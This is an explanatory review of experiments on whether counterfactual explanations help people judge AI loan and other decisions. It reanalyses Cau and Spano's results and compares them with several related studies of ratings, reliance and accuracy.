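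The journal version includes a test that is not in the preprint. It compares every pair of the six conditions and adjusts for the number of comparisons. No pair differed significantly in accuracy. With six groups, a difference must be about 2.85 times its standard error to be significant in such a test, and the counterfactual coefficient was 2.43 times its standard error.

The headline findings on understandability and accuracy also rest on different comparisons. Participants rated counterfactuals as less understandable than feature-based explanations, but the two styles had nearly identical coefficients for accuracy, 0.39 and 0.34. The difference is worth about one percentage point and is much smaller than the uncertainty around either coefficient.

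Cau and Spano nevertheless conclude that designers should move from traditional feature-based explanations to approaches closer to human reasoning, such as counterfactuals. In support, they cite Chae and colleagues (2025), who found that counterfactuals improved performance but that users reported lower satisfaction. They also recommend combining several explanation styles on one screen, which this experiment didn't test because each participant saw only one style.

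### Did the gain come from catching wrong outputs?

After the planned tests, Cau and Spano examined whether the effect of each explanation depended on the system's confidence or on whether its output was right. Confidence made no significant difference to the effects. Correctness did for counterfactuals, and the regression gave these coefficients:

- Decision accuracy, counterfactual explanation: 0.87 (p = .0015)
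- Decision accuracy, counterfactual explanation combined with a right output: −0.84 (p = .0133)
- Reliance, counterfactual explanation combined with a right output: 0.98 (p = .0051)
- Cognitive load, counterfactual explanation combined with a right output: −0.48 (p = .0009)

In a model with a combined term, the plain coefficient usually applies only to the reference level. If wrong outputs were the reference, 0.87 is the effect of counterfactuals on cases where the system was wrong, and the effect where it was right is the sum of the two accuracy coefficients, 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03. The illustration below starts from the pooled accuracies above.

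| | System wrong | System right |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of counterfactuals (log-odds) | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Odds ratio | 2.39 | 1.03 |
| Illustrative change in accuracy | 23.2% → 41.9% | 69.5% → 70.1% |

On this reading, nearly all the benefit came from people overruling wrong outputs, and counterfactuals made little difference when the system was right. This is an interpretation of the coefficients, because Cau and Spano do not name the reference level, but several of their numbers support it.

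The reliance result is the most useful check on which outputs are the reference category. Following the system means deciding correctly when it is right and incorrectly when it is wrong, so an explanation should affect reliance and accuracy equally on right outputs and in opposite directions on wrong ones. If counterfactuals changed accuracy by 0.87 on wrong outputs and by 0.03 on right ones, they should have changed reliance by about −0.87 and 0.03. With wrong outputs as the reference, the combined term for reliance should then be about 0.90, close to the reported 0.98. With right outputs as the reference, it should be about −0.90, which is opposite in sign to the reported value.

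The coefficient of 0.87 has a reported standard error of 0.27, which also fits an estimate based on the wrong outputs. Each participant saw three wrong outputs and five right ones. With 48 people per group, the standard error would be roughly 0.27 for an estimate based on the wrong outputs and about 0.20 for one based on the right ones.

The coefficient of −0.84 shows that counterfactuals helped less when the AI's prediction was already correct than in other cases, not that they confused people. Adding the two coefficients leaves almost no effect when the AI was correct, though the estimate is imprecise enough that a change of several points in either direction is possible. This reading differs from the researchers' own summaries. In the article, Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but "can sometimes confuse users when AI predictions are already correct".

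They also write that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow right outputs, but the arithmetic above implies that reliance on right outputs barely changed and reliance on wrong outputs fell. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, go further and say the loan experiment found better accuracy "when the AI was correct", which is nearly the reverse of what the coefficients imply. Their laboratory's announcement, CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper*, mentions more reliance and less cognitive load when the system is right, but doesn't list an accuracy gain for counterfactuals.

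If this reading is correct, it supports using counterfactuals in human review, because reviewers are there to catch wrong outputs. However, there are several reasons for caution.

The most important limitation is that the system was wrong on only three of the scored applications, and everyone saw the same three. The regression allows for differences between participants but not between applications, so it estimates how other people would do on these three loans, not on other loans where the system is wrong. One especially revealing counterfactual, such as a trivial change that flipped the output, could have produced much of the effect. Individual cases did vary in the pooled results, where two of the wrong outputs each misled just under three-quarters of participants and the third misled 85%.

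The analysis was also exploratory. Testing every condition against both confidence and correctness for three outcomes produces at least 24 combined terms, and some will look notable by chance. Adjusting for 24 tests would lower the significance threshold to about .002. Only the combined term for cognitive load, of the three above, would meet it.

This result is also hard to interpret because the comparison group is unknown. If that group saw the output but no explanation, then counterfactuals helped people resist wrong outputs. If it had no AI at all, then people who saw a wrong recommendation with counterfactuals did better than people who saw no recommendation, which would be much more surprising and more likely to be due to chance.

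Even if the effect is real, its value depends on how often the system is wrong. In the illustration, accuracy rises by almost 19 points on wrong outputs and by less than 1 point on right ones. With this experiment's mix of cases, the overall gain is about 7 points. If the system had been right 83% of the time, the rate shown on screen, the same effects would have added less than 4 points.

Cau and Spano warn that the findings could differ with another dataset, another model or another method of generating the same style of explanation. They also urge caution in applying the results to experts. A loan officer might spot a suspicious counterfactual more easily than these participants, or might already have noticed the problem without one.

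### Did counterfactuals reduce mental effort?

Cau and Spano label the coefficients for cognitive load as log-odds, but they are almost certainly points on the seven-point difficulty scale. For example, the coefficient for high confidence is −0.41, and in the table of eight applications, average difficulty is about 0.4 points lower for the high-confidence cases than for the low-confidence ones.

The combined term of −0.48 means that the effect of counterfactuals on difficulty was about half a point lower for right outputs than for wrong ones, again assuming that wrong outputs were the reference. The researchers conclude from it that counterfactuals reduced cognitive load when the system was right, but that doesn't follow from this number alone. Counterfactuals may have made the cases with right outputs easier, or they may have made the cases with wrong outputs harder and left the others unchanged.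 Telling which happened requires the plain coefficient for counterfactuals, which the article doesn't report.

The second possibility would fit the accuracy result, because people who noticed something odd in the counterfactuals might have had to think harder before overruling the system. This is speculation, but it shows why a lower difficulty rating isn't always better for a reviewer.

### Did it matter how much people enjoy thinking?

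Cau and Spano also measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They used a six-item questionnaire with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems", and split participants at the median score into 143 low scorers and 145 high scorers. They expected the high scorers to benefit more from explanations, and so to decide more accurately and find the task easier.

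They found neither effect. The coefficient was 0.03 for accuracy (p = .78) and −0.08 for difficulty (p = .47). Using the original scores instead of two groups gave the same result. The accuracy estimate is fairly precise. If low scorers got half their decisions right, the 95% interval for high scorers would run from about 46% to 56%, so people who enjoy thinking probably don't have a large advantage, at least on this task. But this test measures average accuracy, so it doesn't show whether such people do better with counterfactuals than with other styles of explanation.

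Both groups also ranked the loan attributes as the most important part of the screen, followed by the explanation and then the AI information. The researchers had expected low scorers to rank the AI information above the explanation. But when the researchers split the same kind of rankings by the system's confidence, the AI information ranked above the explanation for high-confidence outputs and tied with it for low-confidence ones. Each participant saw four applications of each kind, so it is hard to see how both results can be right. The rankings are weak evidence of how much attention people paid to the explanations.

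Cau and Spano suggest that the task may have been too complex for the trait to matter, since earlier studies that found differences used simpler tasks such as choosing music or meals. They also list studying only this one trait as a limitation.

Cau and Spano's other 2025 article did report an effect of need for cognition. They combined the loan data with data from a job-screening experiment and compared feature-based explanations with rules and other summaries of the model's behaviour. In 133 decisions where the system was both wrong and unsure, feature-based explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increase it among those with a high one (p = .041).

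That result needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it. The loan experiment included only one application of this type. The article counts 146 participants from the loan experiment, but only 96 of them had seen the two styles in question. It also reports overreliance of 11% to 28%, but its regression coefficients imply about 62% to 81% for the job-screening task. The researchers left the counterfactual group out of this analysis, so it can't show whether the trait changes how people use counterfactuals.

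## Do other experiments find the same gap between ratings and performance?

Other experiments don't consistently find a gap between ratings and performance. Another loan experiment reports better decisions but lower ratings with counterfactuals, as Cau and Spano did. However, two of its key averages are inconsistent with each other. In two other experiments, people rated counterfactuals highly but didn't perform significantly better than people who saw other explanations. A fourth compared two kinds of counterfactual, and the kind that people rated higher also led to better scores.

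### Predicting the system or deciding the case

These experiments measure different kinds of performance. In a prediction task, people say what the system would output for a case, which tests objective understanding. In a decision task, they say what should happen in the case, which tests decision accuracy. The two tasks have the same correct answer only when the system is right. In Cau and Spano's experiment, someone who predicted every output correctly and repeated it as their decision would have scored 100% on a prediction task but only 62.5% on the decisions.

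Counterfactuals should help people predict a system's output, since each one gives the output for a similar case. But they don't show whether an output is right, which is what a reviewer has to judge.

An explanation can improve people's performance on one task and harm it on another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a display of how much each feature counted in a model overall. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, reports that the display made people better at predicting the model's behaviour but worse at detecting its mistakes.

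Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave an early and more general warning in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading*, based on two online experiments and a think-aloud study. Results from proxy tasks, such as predicting an AI's output, did not predict the results when people made actual decisions. Their opinions did not predict how well they performed on those decisions either. If that holds for counterfactuals, neither a good rating nor a good prediction score is enough to show that a reviewer will decide better.

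### A second loan experiment with lower ratings and better decisions

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), Chae, Lee and colleagues had 179 people decide on four loan applications. The participants were master's students, doctoral researchers and paid online workers, and about 60% had never worked with explainable AI. The applications came from the records of a Dutch lender, but the researchers added invented attributes such as income and credit score. Some of the invented values were random and others followed rules, so that the explanations could include useful information.

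The system was right on two of the applications and wrong on the other two. Some participants read that it was 96% accurate and the rest that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw the same system. For each application, people saw the output and made a decision, then saw a feature-based, rule-based or counterfactual explanation and decided again. This experiment therefore recorded a first decision, which Cau and Spano's did not, although people made it after seeing the output. Both experiments used DiCE to generate the counterfactuals.

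The table combines the two accuracy labels.

| Explanation | Correct before (of 4) | Correct after (of 4) | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 2.13 | 2.33 | +0.20 | .096 |
| Rule-based | 2.33 | 2.38 | +0.05 | .689 |
| Counterfactual | 2.07 | 2.38 | +0.31 | .002 |

Only the counterfactual group improved significantly, and Cau and Spano cite this result in support of their own. But the counterfactual group finished level with the rule-based group and only 0.05 above the feature-based group. It gained the most because it started the lowest, probably by chance.

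Chae and colleagues tested whether each group improved, not whether one group improved more than another. In a rough comparison based on their reported figures, the counterfactual group's gain was 0.11 correct decisions larger than the feature-based group's, with a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.41. So the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals helped more than feature-based explanations.

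The results for people who read that the system was 63% accurate have a more serious problem. With counterfactuals, their average rose from 2.39 to 2.84 correct decisions (p = .002). This accounts for most of the gain, since the average for people who read 96% rose only from 1.70 to 1.85 (p = .294). But after the explanation, the 63% group also agreed with the system on an average of 3.48 of the four outputs. Only two outputs were right, so they must have followed at least 1.48 wrong ones on average, which leaves at most 2.52 correct decisions, fewer than the reported 2.84. Either one of the averages is wrong or the scoring differed from the description. If the agreement figure is correct, the gain was at most 0.13 rather than 0.45.

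The averages for the feature-based group are consistent with each other, and they suggest that its smaller gain came from people following fewer wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs they followed fell from 79% to 68%, while the share of right outputs they followed barely changed (86% to 84%). Chae and colleagues tested only the overall drop in agreement, which was significant (p = .025). The counterfactual group's figures contradict each other, so the same calculation isn't possible for that group, and this experiment can't confirm that counterfactuals help people resist wrong outputs.

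The ratings are easier to interpret. Participants were least satisfied with counterfactuals and found them slightly harder to understand than the other styles. Chae and colleagues give two average satisfaction scores per style, apparently one for each accuracy label. On a five-point scale, these were 3.41 and 3.19 for counterfactuals, 3.66 and 3.39 for feature-based explanations, and 3.80 and 3.61 for rules. They report no significance test for the ratings, but Cau and Spano's participants also rated counterfactuals below feature-based explanations. This second experiment therefore supports the low ratings better than it supports the accuracy gain.

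### Higher ratings without better performance

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They asked 127 people to predict the output of an invented app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five features: the units drunk, the length of the drinking period, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty. Participants first worked through 40 training cases. In each, they made a prediction and then saw the app's output with one of three messages:

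- The counterfactual group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4.
- The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- The control group read only that John was over the limit.

Everyone then predicted the output for 40 new cases, with no feedback or explanation. The accuracy figures below cover both phases. The satisfaction and trust scores are each the sum of eight ratings from 1 to 5.

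| Message | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group (p = .003), but not significantly better than the causal group (p = .245). Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, later summarised the experiment as showing an improvement over causal explanations too, which the test does not establish. The reported averages and spreads give a 95% interval of about −1 to 6 percentage points for the difference between the counterfactual and causal groups, so counterfactuals could still have a modest advantage that this experiment was too small to detect.

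People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations (p = .002) and trusted them more (p < .001). But neither rating differed significantly between the counterfactual and control groups. Much of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of the causal sentences, which scored lowest. A plausible reason, suggested by Warren and colleagues, is that "because he drank 4 units" gives no new information, whereas the counterfactual adds a value at which the output changes.

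In this prediction task, the app's output was always the right answer, so participants had nothing to overrule. Greater trust did no harm here, but it might in a task where some outputs are wrong. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, who gave people explanations from a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Contrastive rules, which state why the app gave one piece of advice rather than another, made people feel they understood the app better. But these people were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

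The type of feature made a clearer difference than the type of explanation. From training to testing, people improved on cases about categorical features (gender and stomach fullness) but not on cases about numerical ones (units, weight and duration). They improved whichever message they had seen, so practice is a more likely cause than counterfactuals.

The number of values a feature can take may matter more than whether it is a category. The cases included 60 different durations and 36 different weights, but only two genders and two stomach states. Accuracy in the test phase tended to be higher for features with fewer values. If this carries over to loans, a reviewer might learn the effect of a missed payment more easily than that of income, even when the counterfactuals for both are equally close to the original case.

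Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more styles of explanation, this time in a decision task. They gave 286 online workers 14 common-sense questions, such as which season would best suit a hiker who dislikes insects and heavy rain and whose allergies flare up when flowers bloom. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five of them. One group saw no explanations, and seven other groups each saw a different kind. The counterfactuals gave the second most likely answer and described how the scenario would have to change to make it the most likely. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, including ones that supported the wrong suggestions.

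At the end, participants filled in a 30-item questionnaire on how clear and usable the explanations were and whether they could reproduce the assistant's reasoning. Counterfactuals had the highest average, 177 out of 210, compared with 167 for feature-based explanations and 158 for no explanation. They scored significantly higher than no explanation (p = .012), but not significantly higher than feature-based explanations. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they accepted the assistant's suggestions, whether right or wrong. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

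Across all participants, those who gave higher ratings were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy). Silva and colleagues conclude that explainability improves performance, but doing well may instead have led people to rate the explanations more generously. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question, before they filled in the questionnaire.

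The ranking also depended on which question participants were asked. During the task, they rated their agreement with one statement about each suggestion: that they understood the reasoning behind it. Counterfactuals came sixth out of eight on this item, with an average of 51. Feature-based explanations averaged 54, similar past cases averaged 57, and a sentence giving the percentage of experts who chose the answer averaged 65. The difference between counterfactuals and the expert sentence was significant (p = .007). However, that p-value is probably too low, because the test treats thousands of answers as independent even though each person gave many.

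The same people rated counterfactuals highest on a long questionnaire but near the bottom on a single question about understanding. Cau and Spano also used a single question, and their participants might have rated the styles differently on a questionnaire that also covered usefulness.

### Ratings and test scores that rise together

In an experiment published in 2024, VanNostrand and colleagues directly tested whether people know how well they understand a counterfactual. Their 252 participants played loan applicants whom an automated system had rejected. Every participant saw one of two kinds of counterfactual, a point or a region. A point gives an exact value for each attribute, such as an income of $854, while a region gives a range for each, such as $412 to $1,013, and guarantees approval for any application that falls within all the ranges.

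Twelve questions then tested what people had understood. Some asked which change was most likely to lead to approval, and others what the system would do with a new application. The rest described an approved application and asked which attribute could undo the approval if it changed slightly. None required participants to judge whether the system should have approved anyone, so a high score shows that an applicant can use the explanation, but not that a reviewer could use it to catch an error.

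People who saw regions answered 9.2 of the 12 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.5 for people who saw points. They also rated their own understanding higher (18.3 against 13.5 out of 25), answered more confidently and were more satisfied. A designer who relied on ratings alone would therefore have chosen the format with the better test scores. But the contrast was unusually large, since a region contains far more information than a point, and someone who sees only a point has little basis for judging an application that doesn't match it exactly.

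Self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for 24% of the variation in test scores. Among people with the same confidence, those who rated their understanding five points higher got about one more answer right on average. Across its full range of 0 to 25, self-rated understanding was associated with a difference of nearly five correct answers, compared with about two for confidence across its range of 0 to 4. VanNostrand and colleagues call confidence the stronger predictor because its coefficient is larger (0.54 against 0.19), but the coefficients are per point, and one point is a much larger share of the confidence scale.

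These figures probably overstate how well individuals judge their own understanding, because the analysis combines people who saw regions with people who saw points. Regions raised both ratings and scores. That alone would produce a correlation of about 0.3 between self-rated and tested understanding, even if nobody could tell whether they understood more than others who saw the same kind of counterfactual. Analyzing each group separately would be a better test of this. Unlike in Silva and colleagues' experiment, participants did not learn which answers were right, so feedback can't explain the correlation.

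### How the experiments compare

The two loan experiments in which people gave counterfactuals low ratings both used sets of changes generated by DiCE. In the two experiments with high ratings, people read one or two sentences written for the experiment. Format may therefore explain the disagreement, but wording alone may not account for it. VanNostrand and colleagues showed the same counterfactuals as a table, as text or on number lines, and found that the format had no significant effect on either self-rated or tested understanding. The experiments also compared counterfactuals with different alternatives. Counterfactuals did well against a causal sentence that repeated a number already on the screen, and less well against a display of feature weights or a simple rule.

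The clearest performance advantages for counterfactuals come from the prediction tasks. Neither of the decision experiments below gives good evidence that people decide better with counterfactuals than with another style of explanation.

| Experiment | Task | Participants | Comparison | Objective result | Subjective result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Decision: accept or reject loans; system wrong on 2 of 4 | 179 students, researchers and online workers | Counterfactual, feature-based and rule-based | Only the counterfactual group improved significantly; final scores almost equal; key averages inconsistent | Counterfactuals least satisfying and slightly harder to understand |
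| Silva and colleagues | Decision: common-sense questions; assistant wrong on 5 of 14 | 286 online workers | Seven kinds of explanation and none | No significant difference in accuracy | Counterfactuals first on the questionnaire, sixth of eight on the single item |
| Warren and colleagues | Prediction: output of a drink-driving app | 127 online participants | Counterfactual, causal and description only | Counterfactuals better than description; no significant difference from causal | Counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted than causal; no significant difference from description |
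| VanNostrand and colleagues | Prediction: behaviour of a loan system | 252 online participants acting as applicants | Region and point counterfactuals | Regions better: 9.2 against 5.5 out of 12 | Regions rated easier to understand: 18.3 against 13.5 out of 25 |

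## Why might an explanation that helps seem hard to understand?

In both loan experiments, people rated counterfactuals below feature-based explanations but decided about as accurately with either. The ratings and the decisions have to be explained separately, because a theory that is right about the ratings can be wrong about the decisions. There is fairly good evidence about why counterfactuals seem harder to understand, but much weaker evidence about why this doesn't make decisions worse, and may even make them better.

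### Readers have to think about two cases

To follow "the output would have been 'approve' with a loan of £12,000", a reviewer has to keep in mind both the real application, which was for £18,000 and was rejected, and an imaginary one for £12,000 that was approved. She then has to work out for herself why the difference matters.

In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Byrne (2019) draws on psychological research to argue that some counterfactuals help people understand a system more than others. According to a central idea in that research, people who hear a counterfactual immediately think of both the facts and the alternative. A causal statement, such as "he was rejected because he asked for £18,000", at first brings only the facts to mind. In experiments, people who hear a counterfactual look at pictures of both possibilities, while people who hear a causal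 statement look only at pictures of the facts. Thinking about the alternative gives people more information but takes more mental effort, which could explain both the low ratings and the good decisions.

However, thinking about two cases doesn't by itself make people dislike an explanation. In Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, people were more satisfied with counterfactual sentences, which changed a single attribute, than with causal ones about the same facts. Cau and Spano's participants saw three altered versions of an application with eleven attributes, so they had four cases to compare, which may be why the explanations seemed hard to understand.

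### Simple displays can feel clearer than they are

The ratings could also differ because people overestimate how well they understand the alternatives, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Byrne, 2023) describes how people think they understand a system very well until they have to explain how it works, and then notice the gaps and lower their estimate.

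Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion with feature-based explanations of loan decisions. They used the same public dataset, type of model and SHAP method as Cau and Spano, but only seven attributes. Participants explored a spreadsheet of loan requests in which red marked values that raised the predicted risk of default and blue marked values that lowered it. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points.

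| When people rated their understanding | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the outputs alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing in writing how the system worked | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions about what the system would predict. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the supervised group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After the online participants saw their results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations. Writing a description led to a clear drop in ratings only in the supervised group, which also spent longer on it.

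Cau and Spano's participants never took a test of this kind. They learned whether their practice decisions were right, but not whether they had read the explanations correctly, so they may have rated feature-based explanations too highly. But Chromik and colleagues didn't test counterfactuals, so their experiment can't show whether people overestimate their understanding of counterfactuals less. Disappointment at a low score may also explain some of the final drop.

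Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) directly compared counterfactuals with other explanations in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people in the UK four explanations of systems that predicted the risk of a disease. The counterfactual was one sentence, for example that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29. It came with a note that this was the smallest change that would flip the output.

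For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Only one could be shown to be true or false from the explanation. For the counterfactual above, one version of that statement was that lowering BMI to 29 would have been enough without changing glucose, which is false. The other statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all the factors. The counterfactual doesn't show whether that is true, because a factor can matter a great deal and still not be part of the smallest change.

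| Explanation | Judged the settled statement correctly | Recognised that the other was open | Ease rating compared with the counterfactual (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of how the output changes with two attributes | 85% | about 24% | +0.9 |
| Importance of each attribute in the model overall | 68% | about 20% | +0.4 |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | – |
| The full model | 50% | about 27% | −1.4 |

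The approximate figures come from the regression coefficients in the paper.

The low ratings of counterfactuals were partly accurate, since people made more mistakes about what the counterfactual stated than about what the chart or the importance scores stated. But they were also less likely to read things into the counterfactual that weren't there. Someone who prefers the importance scores because they seem clearer is therefore partly right and partly overconfident. People who misread the importance scores were more confident in their answers than people who recognised the scores' limits, but there was no significant difference for counterfactuals.

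People who found the counterfactual confusing may simply have chosen "cannot infer" more often, which would have lowered their score on the settled statement and raised it on the open one. But people found the full model much harder to understand than the counterfactual, and they were significantly less likely to recognise what it left open (p = .02). This makes it less likely that confusion alone explains the results. It also shows that a difficult explanation doesn't automatically make readers cautious.

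Even with counterfactuals, 61% of people missed what the explanation left open, only slightly better than the 67% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. Each explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences between explanations may come from how tricky the statements were. Nobody had to decide whether an output was right, so the experiment helps explain the ratings but doesn't show that fewer misreadings lead to better decisions.

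### Does the effort make people more careful?

Counterfactuals might help because they take effort to understand. A reviewer who has to work through a table might examine the application carefully, while one who sees a simple bar chart might glance at the chart and accept the output. If so, the same effort would explain both why counterfactuals help and why reviewers rate them as hard to understand.

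The example-based explanations in the loan experiment help test this idea. They had almost the same three-row layout as the counterfactuals, so they should have taken about as much effort to read. Cau and Spano report that the examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or cognitive load. This suggests that reading three rows of highlighted numbers doesn't improve decisions by itself, and that their content matters.

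This is only a suggestion, because "no measurable effect" could mean a wide range of effect sizes. If the example-based coefficient for accuracy had the same standard error as the counterfactual one (0.16), it could have been as high as 0.30 without reaching even the usual .05 significance threshold. The counterfactual coefficient was 0.39. For people who would otherwise get half their decisions right, coefficients of 0.30 and 0.39 differ by only about two percentage points in accuracy.

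The rows also differed in their outputs. Every counterfactual row has the opposite output to the current case, whereas similar past cases often have the same one. Cau and Spano had expected some people to go along with the most common output among the similar cases. Example-based explanations may therefore have encouraged agreement, while counterfactuals reminded people three times that the output could have been different. If those reminders only made people more sceptical in general, they should have followed fewer right outputs as well as fewer wrong ones. On the most likely reading of the regression, they followed fewer wrong outputs and about as many right ones.

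The difficulty ratings are a second test. If counterfactuals are just laborious to read, they should make every application feel harder by about the same amount. Instead, their effect on difficulty was about half a point lower when the system was right than when it was wrong. That counts against a constant increase in effort, whether from reading the table or from keeping several cases in mind. It fits better with people noticing a problem in some counterfactuals and thinking harder about those applications as a result.

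But we can't tell from the ratings whether things happened in that order, or even whether counterfactuals made the wrong outputs harder to deal with or the right ones easier. There were also only three wrong outputs, so their counterfactuals may have changed more attributes than the others did just by chance.

In a study by Xuan and colleagues, people rated the counterfactual as harder than the importance scores, but spent an average of 2.94 minutes on the counterfactual and its questions, compared with 3.11 minutes on the importance scores. Time is a crude measure of effort, and the counterfactual was short, but there is no sign here that people slow down because an explanation seems difficult.

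### What a reviewer can learn from the altered case

Counterfactuals may instead help because they contain information that the other explanations leave out. They show roughly how close the case is to the system's decision boundary and which changes would move it across.

Seeing how close an application was to the decision boundary probably didn't help people in the loan experiment. A reviewer might reasonably distrust an output that a tiny change would flip, as she might a low-confidence one. But in the scored applications, low-confidence outputs were right more often than high-confidence ones. If outputs near the boundary tended to have low confidence, people who distrusted them would have done worse. The effect of counterfactuals also didn't differ significantly between high-confidence and low-confidence outputs.

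The changes themselves are more likely to help, because a reviewer can judge whether they make sense. Suppose the bank in the earlier examples also deducts 0.15 from the score of anyone who applies by phone, as a fifth of applicants do, even though how people apply has nothing to do with whether they repay. The system rejects Amir and Ben, who both applied by phone. Amir would repay his loan, but Ben would not.

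| | Amir | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £28,000 | £30,000 |
| Loan | £20,000 | £16,000 |
| Missed payments | none | one |
| Score (0.50 needed) | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Score if he had applied online | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Counterfactual on the screen | Approve if he had applied online | Approve if he had applied online for £13,000 |
| Feature-based explanation | Loan −0.21, phone −0.12, income +0.06, no missed payment +0.04 | Missed payment −0.31, phone −0.12, income +0.10, loan −0.07 |

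In Amir's case, the counterfactual shows that the system would have approved the same loan if he had applied through a web form instead of by phone. The rejection depends entirely on something irrelevant, so the reviewer overrules it. The feature-based explanation contains a clue, but it lists the loan amount first, and she could easily conclude that he asked for too much. She would have to compare the numbers with the score and the threshold to see that the phone call led to the rejection.

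Ben's counterfactual looks similar, and the reviewer has just seen how the phone deduction affected Amir, so she overrules this rejection too. She assumes that applying online would have been enough, but it would have raised Ben's score only to 0.41. She also assumes that the attributes on the screen counted most, but the missed payment counted far more. It isn't on the screen because the tool never changes past events. The feature-based explanation would have listed it first.

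Xuan and colleagues tested for these same two mistakes with glucose and BMI, and both were common. One of Cau and Spano's participants praised the counterfactuals for showing which attributes were most influential. A set of three counterfactuals gives some indication of this if the same attribute keeps changing, but it can easily leave out an important attribute.

The information in a counterfactual could improve decisions or make them worse, depending on the case and on how carefully the reviewer reads it. This would explain why counterfactuals made a difference in the loan experiment when similar-looking examples apparently didn't. It would also explain an effect limited to wrong outputs, if those were the ones with strange counterfactuals. Cau and Spano have published the code that generated the counterfactuals, so it should be possible to check whether those for the three wrong outputs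 contained anything odd. Even if they did, most participants knew little about lending and may not have recognised an odd change.

### One interface, or chance?

A single badly designed screen probably doesn't explain the low ratings. Both loan experiments used DiCE. Xuan and colleagues used a different method, a medical topic and a plain sentence instead of a table, and their participants still found counterfactuals harder to understand than importance scores. Showing several counterfactuals doesn't seem to be the problem either. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues in which doing so improved both understanding and satisfaction.

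Ratings of counterfactuals may depend more on what people compare them with, as the earlier experiments suggested. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, participants rated counterfactuals 0.83 points below importance scores for "sufficiently detailed" but only 0.40 points below for "easy to understand". People may be objecting partly to how much counterfactuals leave out, rather than finding them hard to follow. If people's ratings largely reflect one general impression, as Liedeker and colleagues found, that objection would lower the understandability ratings too.

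The accuracy gain is much more likely than the low ratings to be due to chance, since it missed the researchers' own threshold and may depend on three loans. If it was chance, there is no need to explain why counterfactuals help. The low ratings would still need explaining, and the simplest reason is that people find counterfactuals harder to read and overestimate how well they understand other kinds of explanation.

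## Do counterfactual explanations help reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In Cau and Spano's experiment, the apparent gain in accuracy seems to have come from applications where the system was wrong, but there were only three of those. In two other studies that looked at wrong outputs separately, people did better on those outputs with counterfactuals but probably did worse on the correct ones. Counterfactuals may therefore make people more sceptical in general, without making them much better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

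### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose a system is right on 80 of 100 loan applications. The table compares three versions of a reviewer's screen. One has no explanation, one has a persuasive explanation that makes her agree with the system more often whether it is right or wrong, and one has a revealing explanation that exposes some of the system's mistakes. The last column assumes the same rates of agreement, but with a system that is right on only 50 applications.

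| Explanation | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs overruled (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Correct decisions with the worse system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 10 | 66 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 4 | 76 | 55 |
| Revealing | 56 | 16 | 72 | 75 |

With the better system, the persuasive explanation gives the highest accuracy, even though the reviewer catches only 4 of the system's 20 mistakes instead of 10. The bank would do even better without her, because the system alone gets 80 decisions right. With the worse system, the persuasive explanation gives the lowest accuracy of the three.

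Blind trust in the AI could explain the gains in accuracy found in much of the older research. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) and *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) both point out that explanations have often raised accuracy in experiments where the AI was much better than the people.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If an explanation makes people follow both correct and incorrect outputs 20 percentage points less often, their accuracy falls by 12 points when the system is right 80% of the time. But it rises by 5 points when the system is right in only three cases out of eight, as in the next experiment.

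### Judging stroke patients' movements

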